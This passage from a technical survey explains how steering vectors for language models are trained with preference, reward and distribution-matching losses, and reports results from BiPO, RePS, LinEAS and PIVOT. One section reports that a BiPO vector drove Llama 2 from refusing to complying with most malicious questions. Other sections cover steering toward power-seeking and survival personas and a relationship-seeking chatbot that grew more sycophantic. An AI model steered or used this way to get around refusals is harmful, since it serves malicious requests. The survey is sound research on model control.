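The random sign matters once $v$ is large enough for the non-linear layers to distort its effect. Suppose that adding $v$ gives $\Delta = 5$ but subtracting it gives $\Delta = 3$, so that both directions promote the behaviour. A loss computed only with $+v$ would not penalise this. Under BiPO, the steps with $d = -1$ have a margin of −0.3 and a loss of 0.854, which is worse than using no vector at all. Training therefore favours directions whose effect reverses with their sign, so a user can promote the behaviour with $+v$ and suppress it with $-v$. Cao and colleagues' ablations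 vary the layer and the number of training epochs but not the sign, so it is uncertain how much the random sign helps in practice.

The unsteered model is the reference. In the example, the steered model still assigns $r_O$ (−31) a much higher probability than $r_T$ (−38), but the margin is positive because it measures the change from the unsteered model. The reference terms do not contain $v$, so they affect only the size of each pair's gradient, not its direction $g_T - g_O$. Without them, the margin would be $0.1 \times (-38+31) = -0.7$, and the same pair's gradient would be 1.8 times as large.

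A smaller constant $\beta$ lets the vector move the model further from its unsteered behavior before the training signal weakens. For $\sigma$ to pass 0.95, $\Delta$ has to reach about 30 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only about 3 at $\beta = 1$.

### One gradient step as steering

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, state that each step of preference learning is equivalent to steering with a coefficient equal to the learning rate. The last layer gives the simplest case. Let $h$ be the final hidden state and let the two responses be single tokens, $a_+$ and $a_-$. If $W_a$ is the row of the output matrix for token $a$, then

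$$\log p(a_+) - \log p(a_-) = (W_{a_+} - W_{a_-})\cdot h$$

because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. Starting from $v = 0$, where $1 - \sigma(0) = \tfrac12$, one gradient step on the preference loss gives

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\cdot\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(W_{a_+} - W_{a_-})$$

This is ordinary steering with the vector $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(W_{a_+} - W_{a_-})$ and strength $\eta$. Averaged over a batch of pairs, the direction is the mean row of the output matrix for the preferred tokens minus the mean row for the rejected tokens. This closely resembles the difference of means, but it averages rows of the output matrix instead of recorded hidden states. At a lower layer, the backpropagated gradient replaces the difference between rows.

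This derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The step changes the hidden state itself, through one vector that all prompts share. A gradient step on a weight matrix shifts the hidden state by an amount that depends on the prompt.
- It is a single step from $v = 0$. Later steps have different gradients, and the finished vector is their sum.
- The optimiser is plain gradient descent. With AdamW, the usual choice, the first step moves each coordinate by roughly $\eta$ however large its gradient is, which changes the direction.
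- No normalisation stands between $h$ and the output matrix. Most current models have one there, so the last-layer formula is only approximate for them.

The equivalence therefore applies only to the first small step, and a vector trained for twenty epochs can end up somewhere quite different. Wolf and colleagues note that fine-tuning adds up many small changes that serve several behaviours, while steering takes one large step for a single behaviour, so they expect fine-tuning to preserve the model's general usefulness better.

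### What BiPO achieved in 2024

Cao and colleagues tested BiPO on two open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. They compared it with the averaged vectors of Panickssery and colleagues and with Freeform, which extracts vectors from contrasting free-form prompts instead of multiple-choice questions. They mainly tested four personas: seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and accepting changes that would make the model less helpful, harmless and honest. Each persona had between 307 and 642 training pairs, and GPT-4 scored the steered answers from 1 to 4.

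BiPO covered a wider range of scores than either extraction method. In Llama 2, the average power-seeking score was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. For wealth-seeking, the scores were 1.46, 1.89 and 1.25. These shifts are clear but moderate. On the power-seeking scale, 2 is a neutral answer and 3 is one that accepts power within ethical limits, so the average answer with the vector added lay between the two.

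The gap was largest on harmful requests. Llama 2 complied with none of 100 malicious questions, either unsteered or with either extracted vector added, but complied with 73 when the BiPO vector was added. Cao and colleagues also appended adversarial text that raised the unsteered model's compliance to 16%. Subtracting the BiPO vector reduced compliance to 0%, while subtracting the Freeform vector reduced it to 3% and subtracting the other extracted vector left it at 16%.

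The target responses for this test were hard to obtain because an aligned model does not write harmful answers. Cao and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests and used its answers as the targets. The steering vector takes little compute to train, but in this case its training data had to come from a fine-tuned model.

They also added pairs of vectors. The sum of the power and wealth vectors raised the power-seeking score to 2.67 and the wealth-seeking score to 2.30, both higher than with the matching vector alone. The two traits are clearly related, so this is weak evidence that vectors for independent behaviours would combine as well. The vectors trained on Llama 2 also worked in two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, one of them for Chinese.

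On a sample of 1,710 MMLU questions, accuracy was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with any of the four persona vectors. But this test used strengths of 1 and −1, while some of the most striking sample answers come from strengths of 2 and −2. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of the fluency of longer text.

Another experiment compared BiPO with LoRA trained with DPO on the power-seeking data. Scaling the LoRA weights up, down or below zero gave a much narrower range of behaviour than scaling the BiPO vector. This would be expected if training at both signs matters, since DPO never trains the negative direction. However, the LoRA was trained for 2 epochs and the persona vectors for 20, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference.

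### Two later studies that use preference-trained vectors

Psychologists and education researchers have since used the method as a tool. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 3,534 people. They varied the dose, the strength of one BiPO vector, by measured degrees to control how much a chatbot sought a personal relationship with the user.

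To get that vector, they trained 32 candidates on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tried seven layers of the smaller model, from 5 to 23, and nine layers of the larger one, from 9 to 41, and evaluated the vectors after 10, 15 and 20 epochs. They kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and the learning rate at 0.0005, as Cao and colleagues had, but used far more data (15,896 training examples). Language models wrote the conversations, and the preferred response in each pair was the relationship-seeking one.

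Kirk and colleagues first scored the candidate vectors automatically at strengths from −20 to 20, which narrowed the usable range to between −2 and 2. GPT-4o then rated how relationship-seeking and how coherent the answers were. The researchers looked for a steep rise in relationship-seeking with little loss of coherence, and chose the vector at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model after 10 epochs of training.

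The trials used strengths between −1 and 1. Within that range, scores on most of 12 standard benchmarks stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered results, while strengths of 1.5 and −1.5 lowered scores more. Simulated users also had trouble overriding the vector. When they asked the model to change its style, its score at these extreme strengths moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for models given their style by a prompt.

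In the same checks, the sycophancy score rose as a side effect, from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. A preference pair marks which response is better but not why. If warm responses also tend to agree with the user, $g_T - g_O$ contains both traits, and the vector picks up both. The two traits may also share directions inside the model, in which case cleaner pairs would not fully separate them.

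Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, wanted a model to imitate the styles of 21 human mathematics tutors. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the tutors' dialogues, so that it wrote like an average tutor. In each pair, the preferred response is what the real tutor wrote and the other is the fine-tuned model's own reply. They then jointly trained one direction $v$, shared by all the tutors, and a positive strength $\delta_i$ for each tutor $i$. These strengths replace BiPO's random sign:

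$$L(v,\delta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(\delta_i v)\big)\right]$$

Only the product $\delta_i v$ affects the model, so doubling every strength and halving $v$ would change nothing. Lee and colleagues remove this ambiguity by forcing the strengths to average 1. They set $\beta = 1$ and the learning rate to 0.01, and add the vector at layer 32, the model's last.

With a multiplier of 1, the trained vector was too strong and made the model write overly long replies. Lee and colleagues trace this to the loss, which sums log-probabilities over all tokens in a response. If a vector raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, a 10-token reply gains 1 and a 60-token reply gains 6. Long replies can therefore produce larger margins than short ones, so training pushes the vector toward lengthening replies. The position of the edit may make this worse. Little more than the output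 matrix follows the last layer, so a vector applied there that lowers the end-of-text token's score does so by about the same amount at every step.

Lee and colleagues chose a multiplier of 0.5 for their qualitative examples. Across the multipliers they tried, a judge model rated the steered reply closer to the real tutor's style in 54 to 58% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The evidence that the method captures individual tutors is weaker. The learned strengths differ little, with a standard deviation of about 10% of their mean, and because they are all positive, they shift every tutor's replies in the same direction. Much of the gain may come from moving replies away from the fine-tuned model's habits and towards the way human tutors write in general.

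### Reference-free preference steering

Wu, Yu and colleagues object to BiPO's use of a reference model. Steering often aims for behaviour that the unsteered model would be very unlikely to produce, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. They argue that a loss that keeps the model near its starting point works against this. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), borrows from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length. Dividing by length also deals with the length problem.

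Let $y^c$ be the response with the concept and $y$ the ordinary response. For positive steering the margin is

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_v(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p_0(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y^c \mid x),\ 1\big)$$

The weight $\beta^+$ is large when the unsteered model assigns a much lower probability to the concept response than to the ordinary one. The name is slightly misleading, because each pair's weight still depends on the unsteered model.

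The numbers from the BiPO example show how strong this weight can be. With −42 and −30 for the unsteered model, $\beta^+$ is 12. If both responses have 20 tokens and the steered model gives them −38 and −31, then

$$\Delta^+ = 12 \times (-1.9) + 1.55 = -21.25$$

At such a negative margin, $1 - \sigma(\Delta^+)$ is nearly 1, so the push on $v$ is $0.6\,g_{y^c} - 0.05\,g_y$. This mostly imitates the concept response and pushes slightly away from the ordinary one. The margin would reach zero only if the model gave the concept response's tokens a typical probability of about 88%. As the formula is written, the positive half of RePS behaves on unlikely responses like a next-token loss that emphasises the hardest examples.

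The other half of the loss trains suppression, and it does not simply subtract the vector. It removes the hidden state's component along $v$ if that component is positive:

$$\Phi_{\text{null}}(h) = h - \frac{\max(h\cdot v,\,0)}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

With $v = (2,0)$, the state $(3,1)$ becomes $(0,1)$, while $(-3,1)$ stays as it is. Under this edit, the ordinary response should be the likelier one:

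$$\Delta^- = \frac{\beta^-}{|y|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y^c \mid x)$$

Here $\beta^-$ is defined like $\beta^+$ with the two responses exchanged, and is usually 1. The complete loss is $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(\Delta^+) + \log\sigma(\Delta^-)]$. The removal makes sense for suppression, because a state that does not contain the concept needs no correction. However, when Wu and colleagues tested suppression, they added the vector with a negative strength instead of using the removal, so the test used a different edit from the one in training.

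RePS also changes the steering strength used in training. BiPO always trains at 1 or −1, whereas RePS picks a random strength at each step, from 2 to 20 for the Gemma 2 models and from 20 to 200 for the Gemma 3 models. In the RePS experiments, this made results much less sensitive to the other settings. The imitation baseline was also trained with random strengths, so they do not explain the difference in results between the two losses.

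Steering vectors trained with RePS scored higher on AxBench than those trained by imitation at every model size, and those trained with BiPO scored far below both. Wu and colleagues attribute BiPO's low scores to its reference model and cite other work that found BiPO less effective in production-sized models. Yet Kirk and colleagues got close control of a 70-billion-parameter model with BiPO. The two results are compatible if the behaviour being trained matters more than the size of the model. The reference model would do little to hold back a warmer tone, which is already fairly likely in a chat model, but more to hold back mentions of apple trees in a weather report, which are unlikely. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Wu and colleagues say they do not yet fully understand why RePS improves on imitation.

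### Rewards that a program can check

All these losses need responses written in advance by a person or a model. For some tasks, checking a response is easier than writing one. A program can compare the final number of a mathematical solution with the known answer, or run code against tests. Such a check gives a verifiable reward $R(y)$, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and training maximises the average reward over the steered model's own responses.

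The check itself has no gradient, since a small change in $v$ does not change whether a given answer is right. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem by changing how often the model writes each answer:

$$\nabla_v\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_v}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_v}\big[(R(y) - b)\,g_y\big]$$

The baseline $b$ reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average. A common choice is the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt. If the model writes four solutions and only the first is correct, the mean is 0.25, so the first solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The update makes the correct solution more likely and the wrong ones less likely, as training on a preference pair does, but the model has produced these pairs itself.

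This signal has two drawbacks. Every update requires the current model to generate new text, which takes much longer than scoring stored responses. And if all four solutions are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A vector can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. A preference loss does not have this limit, because the target response can come from any source.

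The reward also covers only what the program checks, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether its prose is garbled or clear. Researchers often add a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, which serves a similar purpose to the reference in BiPO.

### Signals without labelled responses

For some behaviours, there is no program that can check the output and no trusted set of example responses. Honesty is one example, because a human judge may not know whether the model believes what it writes. Label-free methods use contrasting prompts instead.

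*AntiPaSTO* (2026) builds pairs of sentences by inserting opposed words, such as "honest" and "dishonest", into a template, so nobody has to write or rank answers. Training then optimizes an edit to shift the model's internal representations in opposite directions at strengths of +1 and −1, under a constraint that keeps the model's text coherent. The two-sided design resembles BiPO's random sign, but the main objective is to separate hidden states rather than to change the probability of a response.

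Vectors can also be extracted without labels by contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" in Turner and colleagues' example, so doing without labels is not an advantage specific to training. A loss on hidden states, like the squared loss behind the difference of means, does not guarantee a matching change in the written answers. A person still supplies the meaning by choosing the words, and the model's representation of "dishonest" may have more to do with stories about liars than with its own false statements.

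### Most of these vectors act at one layer

The signals differ a great deal, but the best-documented preference experiments have a similar layout:

| Study | Model | Layer | $\beta$ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 15 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 31 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Wu and colleagues (RePS vectors) | Gemma 3 12B | 22 | set for each pair | 0.08 |

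Each adds one vector at one layer. Cao and colleagues chose their layer for Llama 2 from the sweep that Panickssery and colleagues ran for extracted vectors, and later confirmed the choice with their own ablation. Wu and colleagues applied RePS at four layers at once, but only with LoReFT and LoRA, so their results do not isolate the effect of adding layers.

None of the losses requires intervening at only one layer. Cao and colleagues used a single layer to limit the overhead of steering, and suggested that using several might work better.

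## Training several layers together

An edit at layer 5 changes the hidden state that every later layer receives. A layer 10 vector derived from recordings of the unsteered model therefore fits states that the model no longer produces once the layer 5 edit is on. Training all the edits against one loss is one way to deal with this mismatch.

### Counting the same shift twice

In a toy residual stream, the hidden state is a single number that the model carries unchanged from layer 5 to layer 10 and on to the output. This number is higher by 1 on examples with the target behaviour, so the difference of means is 1 at both layers. Each value is correct for its own layer, but both measure the same shift, so adding both vectors raises the output by 2, twice the target. Adding vectors extracted at twelve such layers would raise it by 12.

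Joint training, here of both layers' edits against one loss, avoids the overshoot. Call the edits $a$ and $b$, and penalise the squared error of the final value:

$$L(a,b) = (a + b - 1)^2$$

The derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are both $2(a+b-1)$, so every step changes the two edits by the same amount. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, both edits rise to 0.2 on the first step and 0.32 on the second, and they eventually settle at 0.5.

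Other splits also have a loss of zero, such as edits of 1 and 0 or of 3 and −2. Training reaches 0.5 and 0.5 only because both edits start at the same value. The length of a jointly trained vector is therefore poor evidence of how much its layer matters.

The right learning rate also depends on the number of layers. With $k$ edits and a learning rate of $\eta$, each step multiplies the error by $1 - 2k\eta$. At a rate of 0.1, each step removes 20% of the error with one layer and 40% with two. With twelve layers, each step multiplies the error by −1.4, so the error grows.

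Dividing each extracted vector by the number of layers would also fix the toy example. In real models, though, each layer computes new contributions from its input, so the share of the shift at layer 10 that comes from layer 5 varies by model and behaviour, and no fixed divisor works for all of them.

### How gradients pass through later edits

In a real model, the gradient for the vector at layer 5 has to pass backwards through the edit at layer 10. Let $g_{10}$ be the gradient of the loss at the edited state of layer 10. Let $D$ be the Jacobian of the layer-10 edit, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of the frozen layers in between. For one token, and leaving aside the paths that attention opens to other tokens,

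$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_5} = J^\top D^\top g_{10}$$

If the edit at layer 10 is an added vector, $D$ is the identity matrix and drops out. The edit still influences $v_5$, because $g_{10}$ depends on the state after the addition. This is why $b$ appears in the derivative for $a$ in the toy example. If the edit at layer 10 instead halves a coordinate, it also halves the gradient that reaches layer 5 through that coordinate.

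A LoReFT edit can completely block the gradient along some directions. Its Jacobian is $I + R^\top(W - R)$. With $W = 0$, the edit sets its chosen coordinates to fixed values, and the Jacobian becomes $I - R^\top R$, which removes everything along the rows of $R$. If layer 10 has such an edit, it overwrites whatever the edit at layer 5 wrote into those coordinates at that position, so the layer 5 edit gets no direct training signal for writing there.

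The frozen layers also affect how training divides the edit between layers. If they double the value between layer 5 and layer 10, the output shift is $2a + b$. The gradient for $a$ is then twice the gradient for $b$, so training from zero ends at $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.2$, with the larger edit at the layer where it has more effect. A small penalty on $|a| + |b|$ would instead lead to $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$, so training would in effect select a layer.

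### LinEAS: one loss for maps at many layers

*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) applies joint training to toxic text. Its method, LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), gives each chosen layer an affine map, the same scaling plus bias as in RED. LinEAS runs toxic sentences through the model with the maps on and non-toxic sentences with the maps off. The training signal comes from comparing the two sets of hidden states at every layer, unlike the output losses used for preference and imitation.

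The sentences come in no particular pairs, so the loss compares distributions. For each coordinate $k$, it sorts the $n$ values from the toxic sentences, sorts the $n$ values from the non-toxic ones, and matches them in order:

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tilde u_{ik} - \tilde w_{ik}\right)^2$$

Here $\tilde u_{ik}$ and $\tilde w_{ik}$ are the $i$-th smallest values of coordinate $k$ in the two sets. If the toxic values are 4, 1 and 2 and the others are 3, 5 and 2, sorting gives 1, 2, 4 and 2, 3, 5. Every gap is 1, so this coordinate adds 1 to the loss, and adding a bias of 1 to the toxic values would remove it. $\Delta_\ell$ is a sliced Wasserstein distance restricted to the coordinate axes, and the total loss is its sum over the layers.

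The loss treats each coordinate separately, so it misses relations between coordinates. For example, the points (0,0) and (1,1) have the same sorted values in each coordinate as (0,1) and (1,0), so the loss between the two sets is zero. Maiorca, one of the developers of LinEAS, defends this simplification in a later account of the method in the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), arguing that a few dozen sentences are too little data to estimate relations among thousands of coordinates well.

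In the toy example, this loss splits the shift between the layers differently from training on the output. It penalises the error at both layers, $(a-1)^2 + (a+b-1)^2$. The minimum is at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the first layer makes the whole shift and the second adds nothing.

### Cheaper ways to avoid the overshoot

Fitting the layers in order gives the same answer. Lin-AcT, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, uses the same affine maps but computes them in closed form, one layer at a time. After fitting one layer, it can apply that map and record the hidden states again before fitting the next layer. In the toy example, it finds a shift of 1 at layer 5 and nothing left to correct at layer 10.

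Another remedy is to make the edit depend on the state. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) scale each layer's edit by a gate value between 0 and 1. The gate is a small classifier that estimates how much the current state resembles the unwanted examples. They fit the gates on unsteered states, although later layers receive steered ones. They point out that if earlier edits have already moved a state away from the unwanted region, its gate value is lower and the next edit is weaker. If the gate at layer 10 in the toy example fell to 0.1, the total shift would be 1.1.

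They also trained the gates and maps jointly. With only the LinEAS loss, the gates drifted towards 1 everywhere because the loss did not reward leaving a state unchanged. Adding a penalty for changing neutral examples rewarded closing the gates.

So double counting alone does not make joint training necessary. Unlike fitting the layers in order, joint training can adjust an early edit based on its effects in later layers, though whether this helps in practice is an empirical question.

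### What LinEAS achieved

The main test used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. A classifier then measured how often the models wrote toxic text on two sets of prompts, the larger and harder of which is called TET. Two further measures check for damage. One is MMLU, and the other is perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences, which is low when the model predicts them well. Maiorca reports these results, among others:

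| Method | Toxic on TET, Gemma 2 2B | Perplexity | MMLU | Toxic on TET, Qwen2.5 7B | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 13.39% | 14.79 | 53.03 | 25.16% | 10.67 | 74.26 |
| Differences of means, all layers | 2.44% | 23.52 | 26.86 | 9.25% | 12.83 | 48.58 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 7.15% | 14.00 | 52.78 | 19.98% | 9.63 | 74.08 |
| Lin-AcT | 7.76% | 14.78 | 52.43 | 21.64% | 11.42 | 72.18 |
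| LinEAS | 4.02% | 15.46 | 52.22 | 14.95% | 10.91 | 73.67 |
| LoFiT, rewarded by the classifier | 1.76% | 15.43 | 52.17 | 7.11% | 10.91 | 73.87 |

Difference-of-means vectors seem to show the toy example's problem in a real model. Adding them at every layer of Gemma 2 2B almost eliminated toxic output, but MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. In the same model, Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding a vector only at the middle layer did little damage to MMLU accuracy, which was 51.49%, but didn't reduce toxic output, which was 14.04%. In DeepSeek 7B, adding the vectors at all layers raised perplexity above 1,000.

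Double counting probably explains only part of the damage. With 1,024 sentences in each set instead of 32, Gemma 2 2B scored 46.44 on MMLU with the all-layer vectors, so much of the damage came from noisy averages. But DeepSeek 7B broke down just as badly with the extra data. All these runs used a strength of 1 at every layer, and a lower strength might have done better.

LinEAS reduced toxicity more than the two separately fitted methods, with a similar drop in MMLU score. On the easier set of prompts, it lowered toxic output in Gemma 2 2B from 4.00% to 0.73%. LoFiT reduced toxicity more than LinEAS on TET, but its reward came from the same classifier that scored the results, which gave it an unfair advantage. ReFT damaged the models more than LinEAS and removed less toxicity. It needs paired data, which this task does not have, so its poor result is weak evidence of how it performs in normal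 use.

Perplexity on Wikipedia does not measure how well the steered model writes. Inference-Time Intervention lowered perplexity below the unsteered level. A study in which people compared continuations gives more direct evidence. According to Maiorca, they chose LinEAS in 57.70% of cases, Lin-AcT in 18.43% and Inference-Time Intervention in 11.67%, which leaves about 12% for the unsteered model.

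### When joint training makes a difference

The comparison is complicated because each method edited the kind of site where it worked best. LinEAS edited the outputs of normalisation steps and the other two edited the outputs of attention, which gave LinEAS twice as many parameters as Lin-AcT in Gemma 2 2B. The 2025 paper also includes runs of all the methods at both kinds of site, each with 32 sentences per set.

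At the normalisation outputs, LinEAS had the lowest toxicity in all four models tested, while the separately fitted methods made DeepSeek 7B more toxic than it was without steering. At the attention outputs, LinEAS was the worst of the three methods on Gemma 2 2B, with 8.78% toxic output on TET. It was the best on Qwen 7B, with 13.58% against 16.04% for Lin-AcT, but it raised that model's perplexity from 10.67 to 12.52.

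With 1,024 sentences per set, most of the advantage disappears:

| Model | Lin-AcT, toxic on TET | LinEAS, toxic on TET |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.08% | 3.46% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 9.39% | 9.49% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 11.61% | 12.56% |
| Qwen 7B | 13.60% | 13.92% |

On Gemma 2 2B, Inference-Time Intervention did better than both, at 2.68%. Rodríguez and colleagues' own numbers do not support their description of LinEAS as far ahead of all the other methods on this test.

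Joint training therefore seems to help most when data are scarce or the intervention sites are difficult. A plausible reason is that fitting on 32 sentences gives every layer a slightly wrong map. When the maps are fitted separately, their errors carry into later layers, whereas joint training adjusts the maps to each other. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Joint training is slower but still short, taking about 500 seconds for LinEAS on Qwen2.5 7B compared with 30 for Lin-AcT.

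Training with a single loss also allows the edits to be concentrated in the layers where they are most useful. When Rodríguez and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the edits, LinEAS could leave about 99% of the coordinates in Qwen 7B unchanged and still reduce toxicity as much as without the penalty. Perplexity and MMLU improved slightly. For five concepts in Gemma 2 2B, such as "elephant" and "football", training with a strong penalty repeatedly selected the same few layers.

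Jointly trained maps were also easier to combine. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a separate map for each of those five concepts and applied two at a time. Lin-AcT was better at inducing a single concept, succeeding 82% of the time against 73% for LinEAS. But when two maps were combined, both concepts appeared in only 1.3% of Lin-AcT's texts, compared with 19% for LinEAS with the penalty. Asking for both concepts in the prompt produced them in 17% of texts.

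### PIVOT: preference training at twelve layers

LinEAS matches hidden states and does not use the text the model writes. In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead train vectors at twelve layers with a preference loss on the model's replies. Like Lee and colleagues, they study tutoring, but they aim to control what the tutor does next rather than whose style it follows.

They distinguish seven tutor moves. Feedback only judges the student's answer, a pump invites the student to go on, and focusing asks about a step the student has taken. A hint adds a clue, a prompt leaves one short blank to fill, and an assertion gives the answer. Metacognition asks how confident or confused the student feels. These moves have no natural opposites, which is awkward for a method that needs contrasting pairs. PIVOT gets the contrasts from the model's own mistakes, in a loop that it runs for each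 move:

1. Take a tutoring conversation and generate possible replies with the current vectors switched on. Some prompts ask for ordinary tutoring, some for the target move, and some for moves that have been rare so far.
2. Let a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, label the move in each reply and judge whether the reply is relevant and fluent.
3. Pair replies that make the target move, and pass both checks, with replies that make another move.
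4. Give more weight to pairs whose rejected move the model often makes in place of the target.
5. Update the vectors at all twelve layers for 50 steps, then start again with new replies.

Five rounds produce a finished set of vectors at every other layer of Qwen3.5-9B, from layer 6 to layer 28. Training for all seven moves took about five hours on four processors, with the judge running on four more.

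The loss for one move is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-w\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{\ell\in S}\lVert v_\ell\rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of twelve layers, and $\Delta$ is the BiPO quantity without the random sign. The weight $w$ is larger for frequent confusions and smaller when the preferred reply is malformed or too long. Fawzi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\lambda$ to 0.008, and cap the length of each vector at 6.

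The last term is a norm penalty. In the toy example, the squared lengths of the edits add up to 0.5 for edits of 0.5 and 0.5, but to 1 for edits of 1 and 0. The penalty therefore favours spreading an edit over the layers, whether or not that improves steering.

### Hit rates, and the cost of more strength

The hit rate is the share of replies in which the judge finds the requested move. At a strength of 1.5, the results for 60 conversations from three datasets were:

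| Dataset | Hit rate | Relevant | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvoLearn (school earth science) | 88.2% | 96.2% | 93.8% |
| MathDial (school mathematics) | 88.9% | 75.0% | 87.9% |
| StudyChat (university AI course) | 80.6% | 75.2% | 86.8% |

Training used other conversations from ConvoLearn and MathDial but none from StudyChat, so the StudyChat results show that the vectors carry over fairly well to a new subject and to real students. But a quarter of the replies in two datasets failed the relevance check, and about one in eight failed the fluency check. For most moves, the best strength was between 1 and 2. Above 2, relevance and fluency dropped sharply, and the hit rate also fell.

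In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, the same control came with a greater loss of fluency. The focusing vectors produced the right move in 95.4% of replies, but only 60.3% of replies were fluent.

The judge that scored these replies also chose the training pairs, so the vectors may have learned some of its quirks. Fawzi and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels on 160 tutor replies and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This makes gross errors by the judge unlikely, but training could still produce odd replies that the judge accepts and a teacher would not.

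Thirty teachers adjusted sliders for the tutor's moves until they were satisfied with a conversation between the tutor and a simulated student. Twenty-two then preferred that conversation to an unsteered one, three preferred the unsteered one, and five had no preference. Some preference for the steered conversation was to be expected, since the teachers had tuned it themselves.

Vectors for different moves can also be subtracted from each other. At strength 1, the feedback vectors produced the intended move in only 48% of replies, because the model tended to add hints or explanations. Subtracting small amounts of the vectors for the four moves most often confused with feedback raised this to 73%. Increasing the strength to 1.5 instead worked about as well (72%), although subtraction may degrade the text less.

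Fawzi and colleagues also trained BiPO-style vectors at layers 6 to 28 on all the pairs that PIVOT had collected, for the same number of steps. These vectors had lower hit rates than PIVOT for all seven moves. The difference is evidence that generating new pairs during training helps, but not that editing several layers does, since both methods did that.

### The comparison with layer 20

The experiment on the number of layers compares the twelve-layer vectors with a single vector at layer 20. The twelve-layer vectors had higher hit rates for every move (p < .001 for each, corrected for multiple tests). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may well be due to the single-layer vector being a weak baseline.

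Earlier research on Qwen models suggested steering at layer 20, but Fawzi and colleagues found that much earlier layers mattered most. They tested this by switching off the trained vectors at four layers at a time. Switching them off at layers 6 to 12 lowered the hit rate for six of the seven moves, and at layers 14 to 20 for three. At layers 22 to 28, it lowered the hit rate for none of the moves and raised it for metacognition.

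Results from switching layers off are hard to interpret, because the remaining vectors were trained to work with the missing ones. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also trained new vectors for each group of four layers separately. The early group stayed competitive for assertion, focusing, metacognition and pump, and the middle group did well for feedback and metacognition. The late group did much worse on most moves. Training all twelve layers together generally gave the strongest and most consistent results, which is better evidence for using many layers than the comparison with layer 20.

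It is unclear whether the vector at layer 20 was also retrained, because the retraining covered groups of four layers, not layer 20 alone. A figure caption refers to "single-layer steering trained", but the description of the experiment only explains how the vector was scaled. If the vector came from the twelve-layer set, it was trained to produce an effect together with eleven others. In the toy example, doubling an edit of 0.5 makes it a perfect single edit. In a real model, the vector at layer 20 may mostly complete or correct what the earlier vectors do, and then no scaling would make it the best vector for layer 20 alone.

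Another problem is that the scaling is ambiguous. To inject the same total amount in both conditions, Fawzi and colleagues multiplied the layer-20 vector until its length matched the combined length of the twelve edits at strength 1.5. Suppose that each of the twelve vectors has length 1. If "combined" means the sum of the lengths, the single vector gets a strength of $12 \times 1.5 = 18$. If it means the square root of the summed squares, which treats the twelve vectors as one long vector, the strength is $\sqrt{12} \times 1.5 \approx 5.2$.

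The fair strength for the single vector depends on the directions of the twelve vectors. If they all point the same way, their sum has length 18, and a single vector at 5.2 would be too weak. If they are at right angles to each other, their sum has length about 5.2, and a single vector at 18 would be far too strong. Even when the totals agree, the single vector applies the whole change at layer 20, by which point only eight of the twelve edits have acted. PIVOT's results show that steering too strongly lowers the hit rate, so the matched strength may have been too high for the single vector. Testing a range of strengths at layer 20 would have been safer than using one calculated value.

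The experiment shows that twelve layers beat this vector at this strength, but not that they beat the best single layer. Reward-trained vectors allow a more direct comparison between single layers and all layers, and the same question arises with ReFT about sparse and all-layer edits.

### Choosing one layer cheaply

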